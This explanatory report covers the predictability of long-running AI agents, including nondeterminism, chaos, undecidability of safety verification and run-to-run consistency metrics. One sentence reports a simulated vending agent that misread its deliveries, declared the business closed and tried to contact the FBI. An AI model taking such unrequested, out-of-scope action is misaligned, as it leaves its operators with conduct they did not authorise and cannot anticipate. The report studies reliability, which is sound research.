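# Predictability and Regularities in Long-Running AI Agents

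## What it means to predict a long agent run

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools in a loop. The software treats part of the model's text as commands, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces more text. Agents repair code, answer customers, search the web and, in a growing number of tests, manage small simulated businesses. A run is one execution of an agent from a given start until it ends or is cut off. Some runs last minutes, while others last days and include thousands of commands.

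Two runs from the same start can end differently, so anyone who deploys an agent has to ask how well last week's test predicts next week's run. The answer depends on what they want to predict. They usually can't predict the exact sequence of commands, but they may be able to predict how often the agent loses money.

### How an agent works

Suppose a shopkeeper puts an agent in charge of a small grocery's stock for 30 days. The agent starts with $2,000 and empty shelves. It has six tools, which let it read yesterday's sales, count the stock, order from a supplier, set prices, write in a notebook and close the day.

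On the first morning, the software assembles a text from the shopkeeper's instructions, the tool descriptions, the date and the cash balance. The model's continuation of this text includes a command to order 40 cartons of milk. The software recognises the command and sends it to the supplier's system, which confirms delivery for day 4. The software then adds the confirmation to the text and calls the model again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this cycle as a chain of state, output, action, observation and new state. The state includes the goal, the conversation so far, the memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside world.

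An agent needs a separate memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, but passed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history at each step (a token is a word or a piece of one). Older information was available only if the agent had saved it to one of three databases, which served the same purpose as the grocery agent's notebook.

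A trajectory is the ordered record of a run's actions and observations. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define it as one long string,

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K,

where C₁ is the opening text, G_k the model's output at step k, R_k the environment's response, and ⊕ joins one piece to the next. The definition fits software that only ever appends to the conversation. Over a month the software will probably have to drop or condense old messages, and then the string no longer shows what text the model had in front of it on day 20. Hydari and Iqbal accordingly advise operators to log the text assembled for each call as well, along with the command, the tool's result, any retries and the change of state.

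### Why two runs part

The initial conditions are everything fixed at the start. For the grocery, they include the model and its version, the settings for generating text, the instructions, the six tools, the contents of the notebook, the cash, the empty shelves, the supplier's prices and any other agents in the market. A complete list would also include the state of the random-number generator and the hardware that does the arithmetic. Hydari and Iqbal show that if two copies of a model match in all of this, they produce the same text token by token. Equal contexts give equal probabilities, equal random numbers then pick the same token, and so the contexts stay equal for the next step. A whole agent run repeats only if the outside world also gives the same replies. Runs diverge because operators let some of these conditions vary, often because they have no choice. This variation comes from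 four sources.

Random sampling of text is the plainest. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

and draws one token at random. T is the temperature; a low value concentrates the probability on the highest scores. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service agent at T = 1. The probability is 0.637 that it looks up the order, 0.202 that it escalates the case, 0.142 that it asks for clarification and 0.019 that it denies the request. More than a third of runs would leave the likeliest branch at this single point. At T = 0.5 the likeliest branch rises to 0.869. A temperature of zero conventionally means that the software always takes the top token, with no draw at all.

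Even when a model always takes the top token, rounding can make two runs differ. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and the order of addition depends on how the hardware divides the work. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) always took the top token and varied only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). In one example, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. The two answers diverged from that token onward. Greater numerical precision removed most of the effect.

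Customers of a hosted service cannot control the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason such services give different answers to the same request. The grocery agent's order for milk could thus depend on how busy the provider is that morning. Operators with their own servers can avoid this variation if they accept slower output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports repeatable output at an average slowdown of about 34%.

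Bjarnason and colleagues ran an agent twice at temperature zero on the same programming task, adding a method to a component of the web framework Django. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the component and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. In the "search" run, the agent then looked inside a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. A small change of wording can affect the rest of a run because every token becomes part of the input for all later ones, though one case is not enough to establish how often such a change decides the outcome.

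The third source is a changing environment. Deliveries come late, customers buy more on a rainy Tuesday, and web pages change between runs. Fixing the random seed does not control these changes, and *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small variations in tool outputs can make runs diverge even when the model generates text deterministically.

Other agents are also part of the environment, and they react to what an agent does. If a rival shop's agent cuts its prices after the grocery agent cuts its own, a small difference on day 5 becomes a larger one on day 6. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated worlds for 15 days and found that agents built on the same model behaved differently in a population of mixed models than in one built only on their own model.

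### Three targets of prediction

A forecast of the exact path lists every command in order. For the grocery, such a forecast fails almost immediately. If one run orders 40 cartons of milk on day 1 and another orders 45, their stock counts and notebooks differ from day 4 on, and by the second week the two runs may not share a single message.

The outcome distribution gives the probability of each result when an agent is run many times from the same initial conditions. In a hypothetical example, the shopkeeper might find that 70 of 100 simulated months end in profit, 20 roughly break even and 10 run out of cash. These proportions could stay about the same from one batch of 100 runs to the next even if no two runs matched in detail.

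A regime is a broad type of long-run behaviour. The grocery agent may restock steadily, hoard goods until the storeroom is full, or stop trading. The 40-carton run and the 45-carton run can both belong to the steady type. A forecaster can predict which regime a run will settle into without knowing the path it will take to get there.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a close published counterpart to the grocery, put agents in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with 18 tools, a notebook, 40,000 yuan in cash and a catalogue of 1,372 products. It ran five models three times each in the same frozen world with the same random seed, so the differences came from the agents' own choices and the demand those choices produced. Final assets still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11% of the mean for the steadiest models and 46% for Kimi K3. The coarse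 results were much more regular. All 15 runs finished with more than the starting capital. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based stock controller in all three of its runs, and no run of any other model did.

A coarse forecast is easy to get right, sometimes because it rules out little. Every run in *AutoVend* ended above its starting capital, so predicting that outcome could not have distinguished a good model from a poor one. In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated supermarket, only a small subset of seven models survived the 180 days. Survival is no finer a target than profit, but a forecast of survival there had a real chance of being wrong.

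The initial conditions also do not always determine the regime. Backlund and Petersson gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, five runs with a starting balance of $500. Its mean final worth was about $2,218, and its worst run ended at $476. In the shortest run, the agent mistook the delivery dates, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept coming. A forecaster who knew all the starting conditions could at best have assigned a probability to that ending. That ending is not visible in the mean, so single headline figures, such as the mean over five simulated years in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, should be read with caution.

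### Why length matters

Let an agent get each step right with probability 0.99, and let a run succeed only if all 100 of its steps are right. Then

P(success) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an agent completes each step with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a failure. Raising that probability to 0.999 increases its chance of completing 100 steps from about 0.37 to about 0.90. Small differences in per-step reliability therefore become large differences over a month. Researchers measure the real decline through an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

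One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the steps are independent, so success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. Suppose instead that half of all runs are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with 98% success per step. The average over steps is still 99%, but 57% of the runs now succeed, because the errors cluster in the hard ones. Errors can also cluster within a run, when one mistake leaves behind a false note that causes three more mistakes.

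It also assumes that no error can be undone. If the grocery agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the success rate returns to about 90%.

Observed runs break both assumptions, though not always in the agent's favour. In *AutoVend*, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent tried on day 163 to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three. The simulator rejected the commands, and the agent sent all three units to one machine. On day 168 it issued the same four impossible commands and made the same repair. The agent could recover from the error but was prone to repeat it. Backlund and Petersson found that the older models in *Vending-Bench* seldom recovered once a run derailed. The product of step probabilities is best read as a baseline, and the gap between it and the measured success rate shows how much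 clustering and repair matter.

It also matters what counts as a "step". GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3,950 tool calls per run in *AutoVend*. If each call had a 1% chance of ruining the run, practically no run would have reached the end. For a run of that length to have a 50% chance of finishing, ruinous errors can occur in no more than about one in 5,700 calls.

### How to score a forecast

Most forecasts of agent runs are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the month ends in profit. One run cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong, so forecasters score many forecasts together.

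| Forecast of success | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | success (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | success (1) | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | failure (0) | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | failure (0) | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the mean of the squared gaps, here 0.70/4 = 0.175, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score from 1, so that higher is better. On that scale, these four forecasts would get 0.825.

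The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating their true belief. If the real chance of success is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when f = q, where it equals q(1 − q). If the grocery agent makes a profit in 70% of its runs, no forecast from the initial conditions alone can average better than 0.21. To get a lower score, a forecaster has to observe the run as it unfolds.

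AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank the runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. The table has four such pairs. The success at 0.9 ranks above both failures, and the success at 0.6 ranks above the failure at 0.2 but below the one at 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Dividing all four forecasts by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.75 because the order stays the same, but it worsens the Brier score to 0.43.

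Dividing the forecasts by ten destroys their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of the runs with a forecast near 80% succeed. Rabanser and colleagues check this by sorting forecasts into bins, taking the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Four forecasts are far too few for this check. Good calibration also doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 70% of grocery runs succeed, someone who says 70% before every run is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

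The observed frequency is an uncertain estimate of the true success rate. If 7 of 10 runs succeed, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). With 70 successes in 100 runs, it narrows to between 60% and 78%. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate, provided that the runs are independent and start from the same conditions.

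A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the sample. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that repeated runs had diverged by the second step in 18.8% of tasks, with an interval of 16.2% to 21.6%. The interval is narrow, but it pools four models whose rates ranged from 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5 to 50.5% for Llama, so there is no reason to expect a fifth model's rate to fall inside it. With small samples, the interval can be wide even when the results look decisive. GPT-6.1 Sol won all three of its runs of *AutoVend*, but the same method gives an interval of 44% to 100% for its win rate.

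## Theoretical limits on predicting agents

More runs narrow a confidence interval, but some limits on forecasting would remain after a million runs. The forecaster may have watched the agent only in conditions that no longer hold, or may know a run's starting conditions only approximately. Even a forecaster who knows the starting conditions exactly may have no faster way to predict the outcome than to carry out the run.

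### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Suppose the shopkeeper has watched the grocery agent long enough to know exactly how often each of its choices leads to a profitable day. Then a strike makes every delivery late. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer in her position can deduce about the agent's next choice.

They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has a set of variables, a rule that computes each variable from some of the others, and random background factors that nobody observes. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. In the grocery, lateness would normally depend on traffic, and the strike would set it to "late" every day.

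Bellot and colleagues treat the agent as if it had its own causal model, which may differ from the real one. This internal model contains the agent's decision, the information available when it decides, and a utility Y between 0 and 1. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility in this model. The model only has to reproduce the agent's choices, so they make no claim about the machinery inside the agent. They also assume that the agent is grounded: for every decision, its internal model gives observable results the same probabilities as the environment in which the observer watched it. In that environment, the observer can work out the agent's choice from the data.

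After an intervention, the choice depends on the preference gap between two decisions,

Δ(d over d*) = E[Y | d] − E[Y | d*],

where both expectations come from the internal model under the new conditions. The observer doesn't know which internal model the agent has, so she must consider every model that fits her data. If the gap is positive in all of them, the agent will not choose d*. An agent is weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision she rules out is the dangerous one.

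In the main example of Bellot and colleagues, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Each patient has a blood-pressure reading Z of 0 or 1 and belongs to one of five equally common types that nobody can observe. The table gives the outcome for each type, where 1 is good. The last two columns show what two internal models, A and B, predict if a second drug sets Z to 1 for everyone.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual result, treatment 0 / 1 | Z set to 1, model A, 0 / 1 | Z set to 1, model B, 0 / 1 |
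|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the usual results exactly. Once everyone takes the second drug, an agent with model A chooses treatment 1 and an agent with model B chooses treatment 0. The observer cannot determine which agent she has from any amount of data from the old environment.

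The data still narrow the range of possible gaps. Types 1 and 4, 40% of patients, already have Z = 1, so the observer knows their results. She doesn't know how the other 60% would fare with Z = 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of that 60% and treatment 0 succeeds for all of them, so the gap is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the best case, the reverse happens and the gap is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without any data, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

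The first theorem generalises this calculation. For a binary utility and an agent with no further information about the case, the observer can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, z) − P_d*(Y = 1, z) > 1 − P_d*(z),

where z is the new condition. The left side is the lead that d has built up in cases where z already held, and the right side is the share of cases in which it did not. If the decision has no effect on how often z occurs, the lead cannot exceed the share of cases with z. A condition that held in less than half of the observations can therefore never rule anything out. If deliveries to the grocery were late on one day in ten, the shopkeeper's records would not meet this standard for a month of late deliveries, however many years they covered.

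Data from several environments tighten the bounds. If the observer knows only that some mechanism has changed, but not how, she cannot rule anything out. The bounds also widen if the agent pursues a proxy for the utility she measures. In the medical example, if a good measured result also counts as good for the agent at least 90% of the time, the lower bound on treatment 1's lead falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If she knows nothing about the proxy, the bound falls to −1.

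These theorems describe the worst case over every internal model that fits the data, however odd. A forecaster who has reason to think model A is far more common than model B can still predict treatment 1 and usually be right. The theorems also concern a single choice by an agent that maximises expected utility, whereas a language model samples its commands and issues thousands of them in a run. They don't give an error rate for the grocery agent, but they show that its record in ordinary months can't by itself guarantee what it will do in a strike. The shopkeeper therefore has good reason to include late deliveries in her tests.

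### Chaos and the logistic map

Now let the environment stay the same, and suppose that the forecaster knows the rule that drives a system but has a slightly wrong value for its starting state. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast a very small error grows:

|δ_t| ≈ |δ_0| · e^(λt),

where δ_0 is the error at the start and δ_t the error after t steps. If λ is negative, the error dies out. A positive λ means exponential growth, the usual mark of chaos in a system that stays within bounds. For a rule x → f(x) with a single variable, each step multiplies a tiny error by the slope of f at that point, so λ is the long-run average of ln |f′(x)|.

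The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is a standard example. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another. From 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. To see how errors grow, write x = sin²θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step simply doubles the angle, along with any error in it. The exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. An error of one in a million doubles 20 times before it reaches the size of the whole range, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A forecaster who measures the start a thousand times more accurately gains only ten more steps.

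The long-run frequencies are easy to forecast. For almost every start, repeated doubling spreads the angle evenly between 0° and 90°, once angles beyond 90° are folded back. Since x is below 0.25 when sin θ is below 0.5, which means θ is below 30°, x spends one third of its time below 0.25. Beyond step 20, a forecaster with the one-in-a-million error can do no better than say "one third" each time. That forecast is calibrated, and its Brier score is ⅓ × ⅔ ≈ 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying one half. It is nearly useless for predicting whether x will be below 0.25 at step 50, but it gives almost exactly the fraction of the next 10,000 steps on which x will be below 0.25.

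### Conditions for applying this to agents

The argument assumes that the same rule applies at every step, as it does in the logistic map. But a provider may replace the grocery agent's model between two batches of runs, and suppliers and customers change their habits. The agent also changes its own later input whenever it writes in its notebook. A forecaster can keep the rule fixed by counting the notebook and the conversation as part of the state, but then the state keeps growing. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers, that a growing context never returns to an earlier state. The usual theorems about long-run frequencies therefore do not apply directly to text generation.

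It also needs enough mixing, meaning that the system forgets where it started and the share of time it spends in each region is the same for almost any start. Even the logistic map has exceptions, since a start at exactly 0.75 stays there forever. In the grocery, the agent may never recover from running out of cash, so the shopkeeper can learn little about the share of profitable days in other runs from one long run that went bankrupt on day 9.

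Farid measured a simple failure of mixing in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which tends to repeat the same phrase over and over. At each token, the chance of leaving the loop depends on the gap Δ between the score of the repeated token and that of its best competitor. With one competitor at temperature T, it is

P(leave) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T)).

The model became more likely to keep repeating itself the longer it had done so. The median gap at the easiest exit in each cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, that increase would cut the chance of leaving at this exit from about 33% to 0.07%.

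The gaps eventually levelled off, so an endless generation would leave the loop with probability one, but real generations are finite. At a temperature of 0.31, the median probability of staying in a loop to the end of a 320-token text was 0.89. A newer reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, never looped exactly on 18 maths problems, but at a temperature of 0.2 it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 attempts reached the 1,024-token limit. Both models are far smaller than those behind current agents, so these numbers don't carry over to them. The results do show that a system can mix in theory and still stay stuck for a whole run. A later part of this report covers the separate empirical question of whether larger models settle into attractors when they converse.

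Estimating the distribution of outcomes does not require mixing. If the shopkeeper runs the agent 1,000 times independently from the same initial conditions, the share of profitable runs will probably be close to the true probability of profit. She needs mixing only to replace the 1,000 runs with one very long run, or to apply the result to different initial conditions.

### What researchers have measured in language models

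In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, for this kind of sensitivity. They made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt and compared the resulting hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. They always chose the model's most probable next token, so that sampling could not cause a difference.

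At first, the two runs produced the same tokens and their hidden states could move closer together, which gives a negative exponent over that stretch. But the disturbance remained, and at some point it changed which of two closely matched tokens was chosen. The different token became part of one run's input, and the runs separated quickly until the distance between them levelled off. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. The two Django runs in the previous section diverged in a similar way.

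This growth comes in jumps, so an exponential curve fits it poorly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that no robust global estimate of the Lyapunov exponent is possible because tokens are discrete. They recommend instead measuring the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens that two runs generate before they first differ. An evaluator can measure it from text alone, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. For example, two runs of the grocery agent may first differ at the tenth word and still order the same milk.

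They also limited how many earlier tokens the model could use. With a very short window, the runs diverged almost at once. With an intermediate window, identical new tokens pushed the disturbed prompt out of range before it changed any choice, and the runs never diverged. With long windows, the runs did diverge, but later than with very short ones. So a small difference can disappear if the software drops the text containing it before it changes a choice. In an agent, a different order or notebook entry would usually remain after the text was dropped.

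The paper presents these patterns as signatures of chaos and adds evidence from the geometry of the hidden states. The evidence directly shows sensitivity to small changes, but it is weaker for chaos in the strict sense. Rounding limits how small a disturbance can be, so nobody can test the vanishingly small errors that the definition requires. The results on diverging runs come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had no tools or external environment to interact with. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.6 also disrupted the geometric structure in the last layer, and deployed agents commonly use random sampling.

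Farid likewise concludes that nobody in the wider literature has yet measured the exponent for errors that grow from token to token in a language model. According to the review, Jones (2026) found positive exponents over finite stretches, but in a modified system that feeds back an average of possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Researchers have also measured exponents across a model's layers, but these describe how a disturbance spreads while the model computes a single token, so they can't be converted into a number of tool calls. Without a known λ for agents, the formula that gave 20 steps for the logistic map, log(1/δ)/λ, can't be applied to them, and any claim that agents become unpredictable after a certain number of steps needs other evidence.

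An earlier attempt to apply these tools to language models, by Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, is now mainly of historical interest. They defined "quasi-Lyapunov" exponents, one for layers and one for repeated generation, because a model has few layers and each applies a different function. They measured the one for layers. They also zeroed the 5% of values closest to zero in each layer's output, which reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. They took this as confirmation of chaos, but it is a poor test of sensitivity to the starting point because a change at every layer damages the whole computation.

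### Undecidability

Chaos limits prediction when the starting state is known imperfectly, but results from the theory of computation apply even when the forecaster has the agent's complete code and input. The best known is Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a program that adds one to any number. No general method can recognise all such programs, since they can be written in infinitely many ways.

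*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof, which starts from the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. For any program M and its input, we can build a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, adds one to a number. The new program is an "add one" program exactly when M stops. An algorithm that could always recognise "add one" programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

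In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) describe an agent with tools that asks a computer to run a harmless program p and, if p returns a result, asks it to run a dangerous program q. Predicting whether the agent will run q means predicting whether p stops, so no algorithm can do it for all inputs. They also show that any yes-or-no predictor is wrong about some agent, because someone can build an agent that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

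Random sampling does not remove these limits. Franco and Gershenson treat the random draws as an extra input to a deterministic agent, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses a similar step to apply Rice's theorem to agents that interact with an environment. The original theorem covers only a program's final answers, but an agent can do harm before it reaches one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem to observable behaviour, including the operations a program carries out as it runs.

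If the grocery run ends after 30 days and the software stops any tool that takes longer than an hour, the shopkeeper can carry out one fully specified run to find out whether it reaches a bad state. The halting trick no longer works, because every program either finishes or times out. Franco and Gershenson accept that safety becomes decidable when context, values and running time are all bounded, but they prove that it remains PSPACE-complete. Every known general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The difficulty is in checking every possible case, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

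### Irreducibility and probabilistic forecasts

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, developed in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), concerns finite runs. He argues that for many simple systems, the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to compute essentially all million. His best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells from each cell and its two neighbours. Nobody has found a formula for the colour of the centre cell at a distant step that avoids working through the earlier steps. Irreducibility differs from chaos. The logistic map is chaotic, but anyone who knows the starting angle θ precisely enough can compute its value at step t directly as sin²(2ᵗθ).

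Wolfram's general claim about irreducible systems is a conjecture supported by examples, and no proof covers language-model agents. Even if it holds for them, it changes little for evaluators, who may have to run an agent to learn what it does but already work that way. Simulating a month also takes much less than a month, because the simulation can skip the time spent waiting. A system's totals can also be regular even when its details are irreducible. In the steps of Rule 30 computed so far, for example, the centre cell is black about half the time, although no one has proved that this continues.

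None of these arguments excludes good probabilistic forecasts. Undecidability rules out a method that gives the right answer for every agent and every input, but a forecaster can be right about most of the agents that people actually deploy. She can also estimate a probability by sampling. If an event either happens or doesn't happen before the cut-off, and n independent runs start from the same conditions, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that

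P(|observed share − true probability| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 738 runs, the observed share lies within five percentage points of the true probability at least 95% of the time. This bound assumes nothing about how the agent works, so it also holds for chaotic or irreducible agents.

The guarantee depends entirely on the runs being independent and the conditions identical. If all 738 runs share one simulated supplier who never delivers late, the result applies only to a shop with such a supplier, and the shopkeeper faces Bellot and colleagues' problem again as soon as the strike begins. A margin of five percentage points is also far too coarse for rare disasters. If the agent empties the till in one run out of 10,000, then 738 runs will most likely contain no case of it.

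## Experiments that repeat the same task

An evaluator has to run an agent many times from the same start to estimate an outcome distribution, but agent benchmarks usually report one success rate from one run of each task. Suppose the shopkeeper tests two agents on 100 stock-keeping tasks. The first always completes the same 80 and always fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of completing each task. Both agents score about 80% when each task is run once, but the shopkeeper can avoid the first agent's failures by not assigning it those 20 tasks, while the second agent could fail any task.

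### Consistency in result, path and cost

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran every task five times to tell such agents apart. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the team used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends in the right state. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

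Their measure of outcome consistency is

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of successful runs on task t. A success-or-failure result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if a task always ends the same way and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

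An agent that fails every run also counts as consistent by this measure, so a second measure is needed that counts only success. One is pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to τ-bench. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals pᵏ, while pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

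| Success rate on the task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% | over 99.99% |

If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, its success looks almost certain under pass@5 and rather doubtful under pass^5. A programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works should use pass@5, while a shopkeeper whose agent places five real orders should use pass^5. Over her 100 tasks, the first agent has a pass^5 of 80% and the second 33%, a difference that nobody could compute from their shared success rate.

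Five runs give only a rough score for a single task. They also make agents look steadier than they are, because chance tends to push p̂ away from one half. For K independent runs, the expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K. With five runs, a task with a true success rate of 80% scores 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and a task with a true rate of 50% scores 0.20 instead of 0. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

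Two runs can also reach the same result by different paths. Rabanser and colleagues compare every pair of runs in two ways. For the distribution of actions, they record what share of a run's actions were searches, file reads and so on, and compare these shares p and q by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 and KL(p‖m) = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i/m_i).

It is 0 for identical shares and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. For the order of actions, they use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each consistency score is 1 minus the average over all pairs and tasks:

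C_distribution = 1 − mean JSD(p, q),
C_sequence = 1 − mean [Lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)].

If an agent reads the sales, counts the stock, places orders and sets prices in one run of the grocery task, and in another run takes the same steps but counts the stock first, the distribution score is 1. The sequence score is 0.5, since two of the four positions have to change.

The measure of resource consistency is

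C_res = exp(−(1/|R|) Σ_r σ_r/μ_r),

where R is the set of resources, such as money, time and calls to the model, and σ_r and μ_r are the standard deviation and mean of each across runs. The researchers count only successful runs here, so that cheap early failures don't distort the figure. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource, the score is 0.61. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, trajectory and resources.

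### Small gains over two years

The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under faults and rewording, and predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, including the newest.

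Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in varying order, as in the two grocery runs. Their costs varied most on GAIA, where an agent may need two web pages on one attempt and a dozen on the next. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily from easy to hard tasks, and some models were most consistent on the hardest tasks because they nearly always failed them. The team had expected the least consistent results on tasks of medium difficulty, because outcomes vary most when the success rate is near one half.

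Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Consistent failure could also explain part of the pattern, since a weak model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. When choosing a model by this score, it helps to check pass^k as well.

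Repeating an identical task also leaves out the variation in real customers' requests. The team made tools fail at random with 20% probability, changed the format of the tools' replies, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the tool failures and new formats well, but several lost accuracy when they received the same request in different words. An agent that passes all five identical runs may still fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

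After each run, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Claude models. Agents' ability to rank their successes above their failures by confidence, measured by AUROC, improved on τ-bench but stalled on GAIA and fell for some recent models. Part of the apparent overconfidence on τ-bench came from faulty tasks, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty tasks, calibration improved for almost all agents, but consistency did not improve reliably.

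These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of agent software, so different software could change the ranking. But the slow progress on GAIA is hard to attribute to a single model or company, because models from all three providers had similar results.

### Why temperature zero leaves differences

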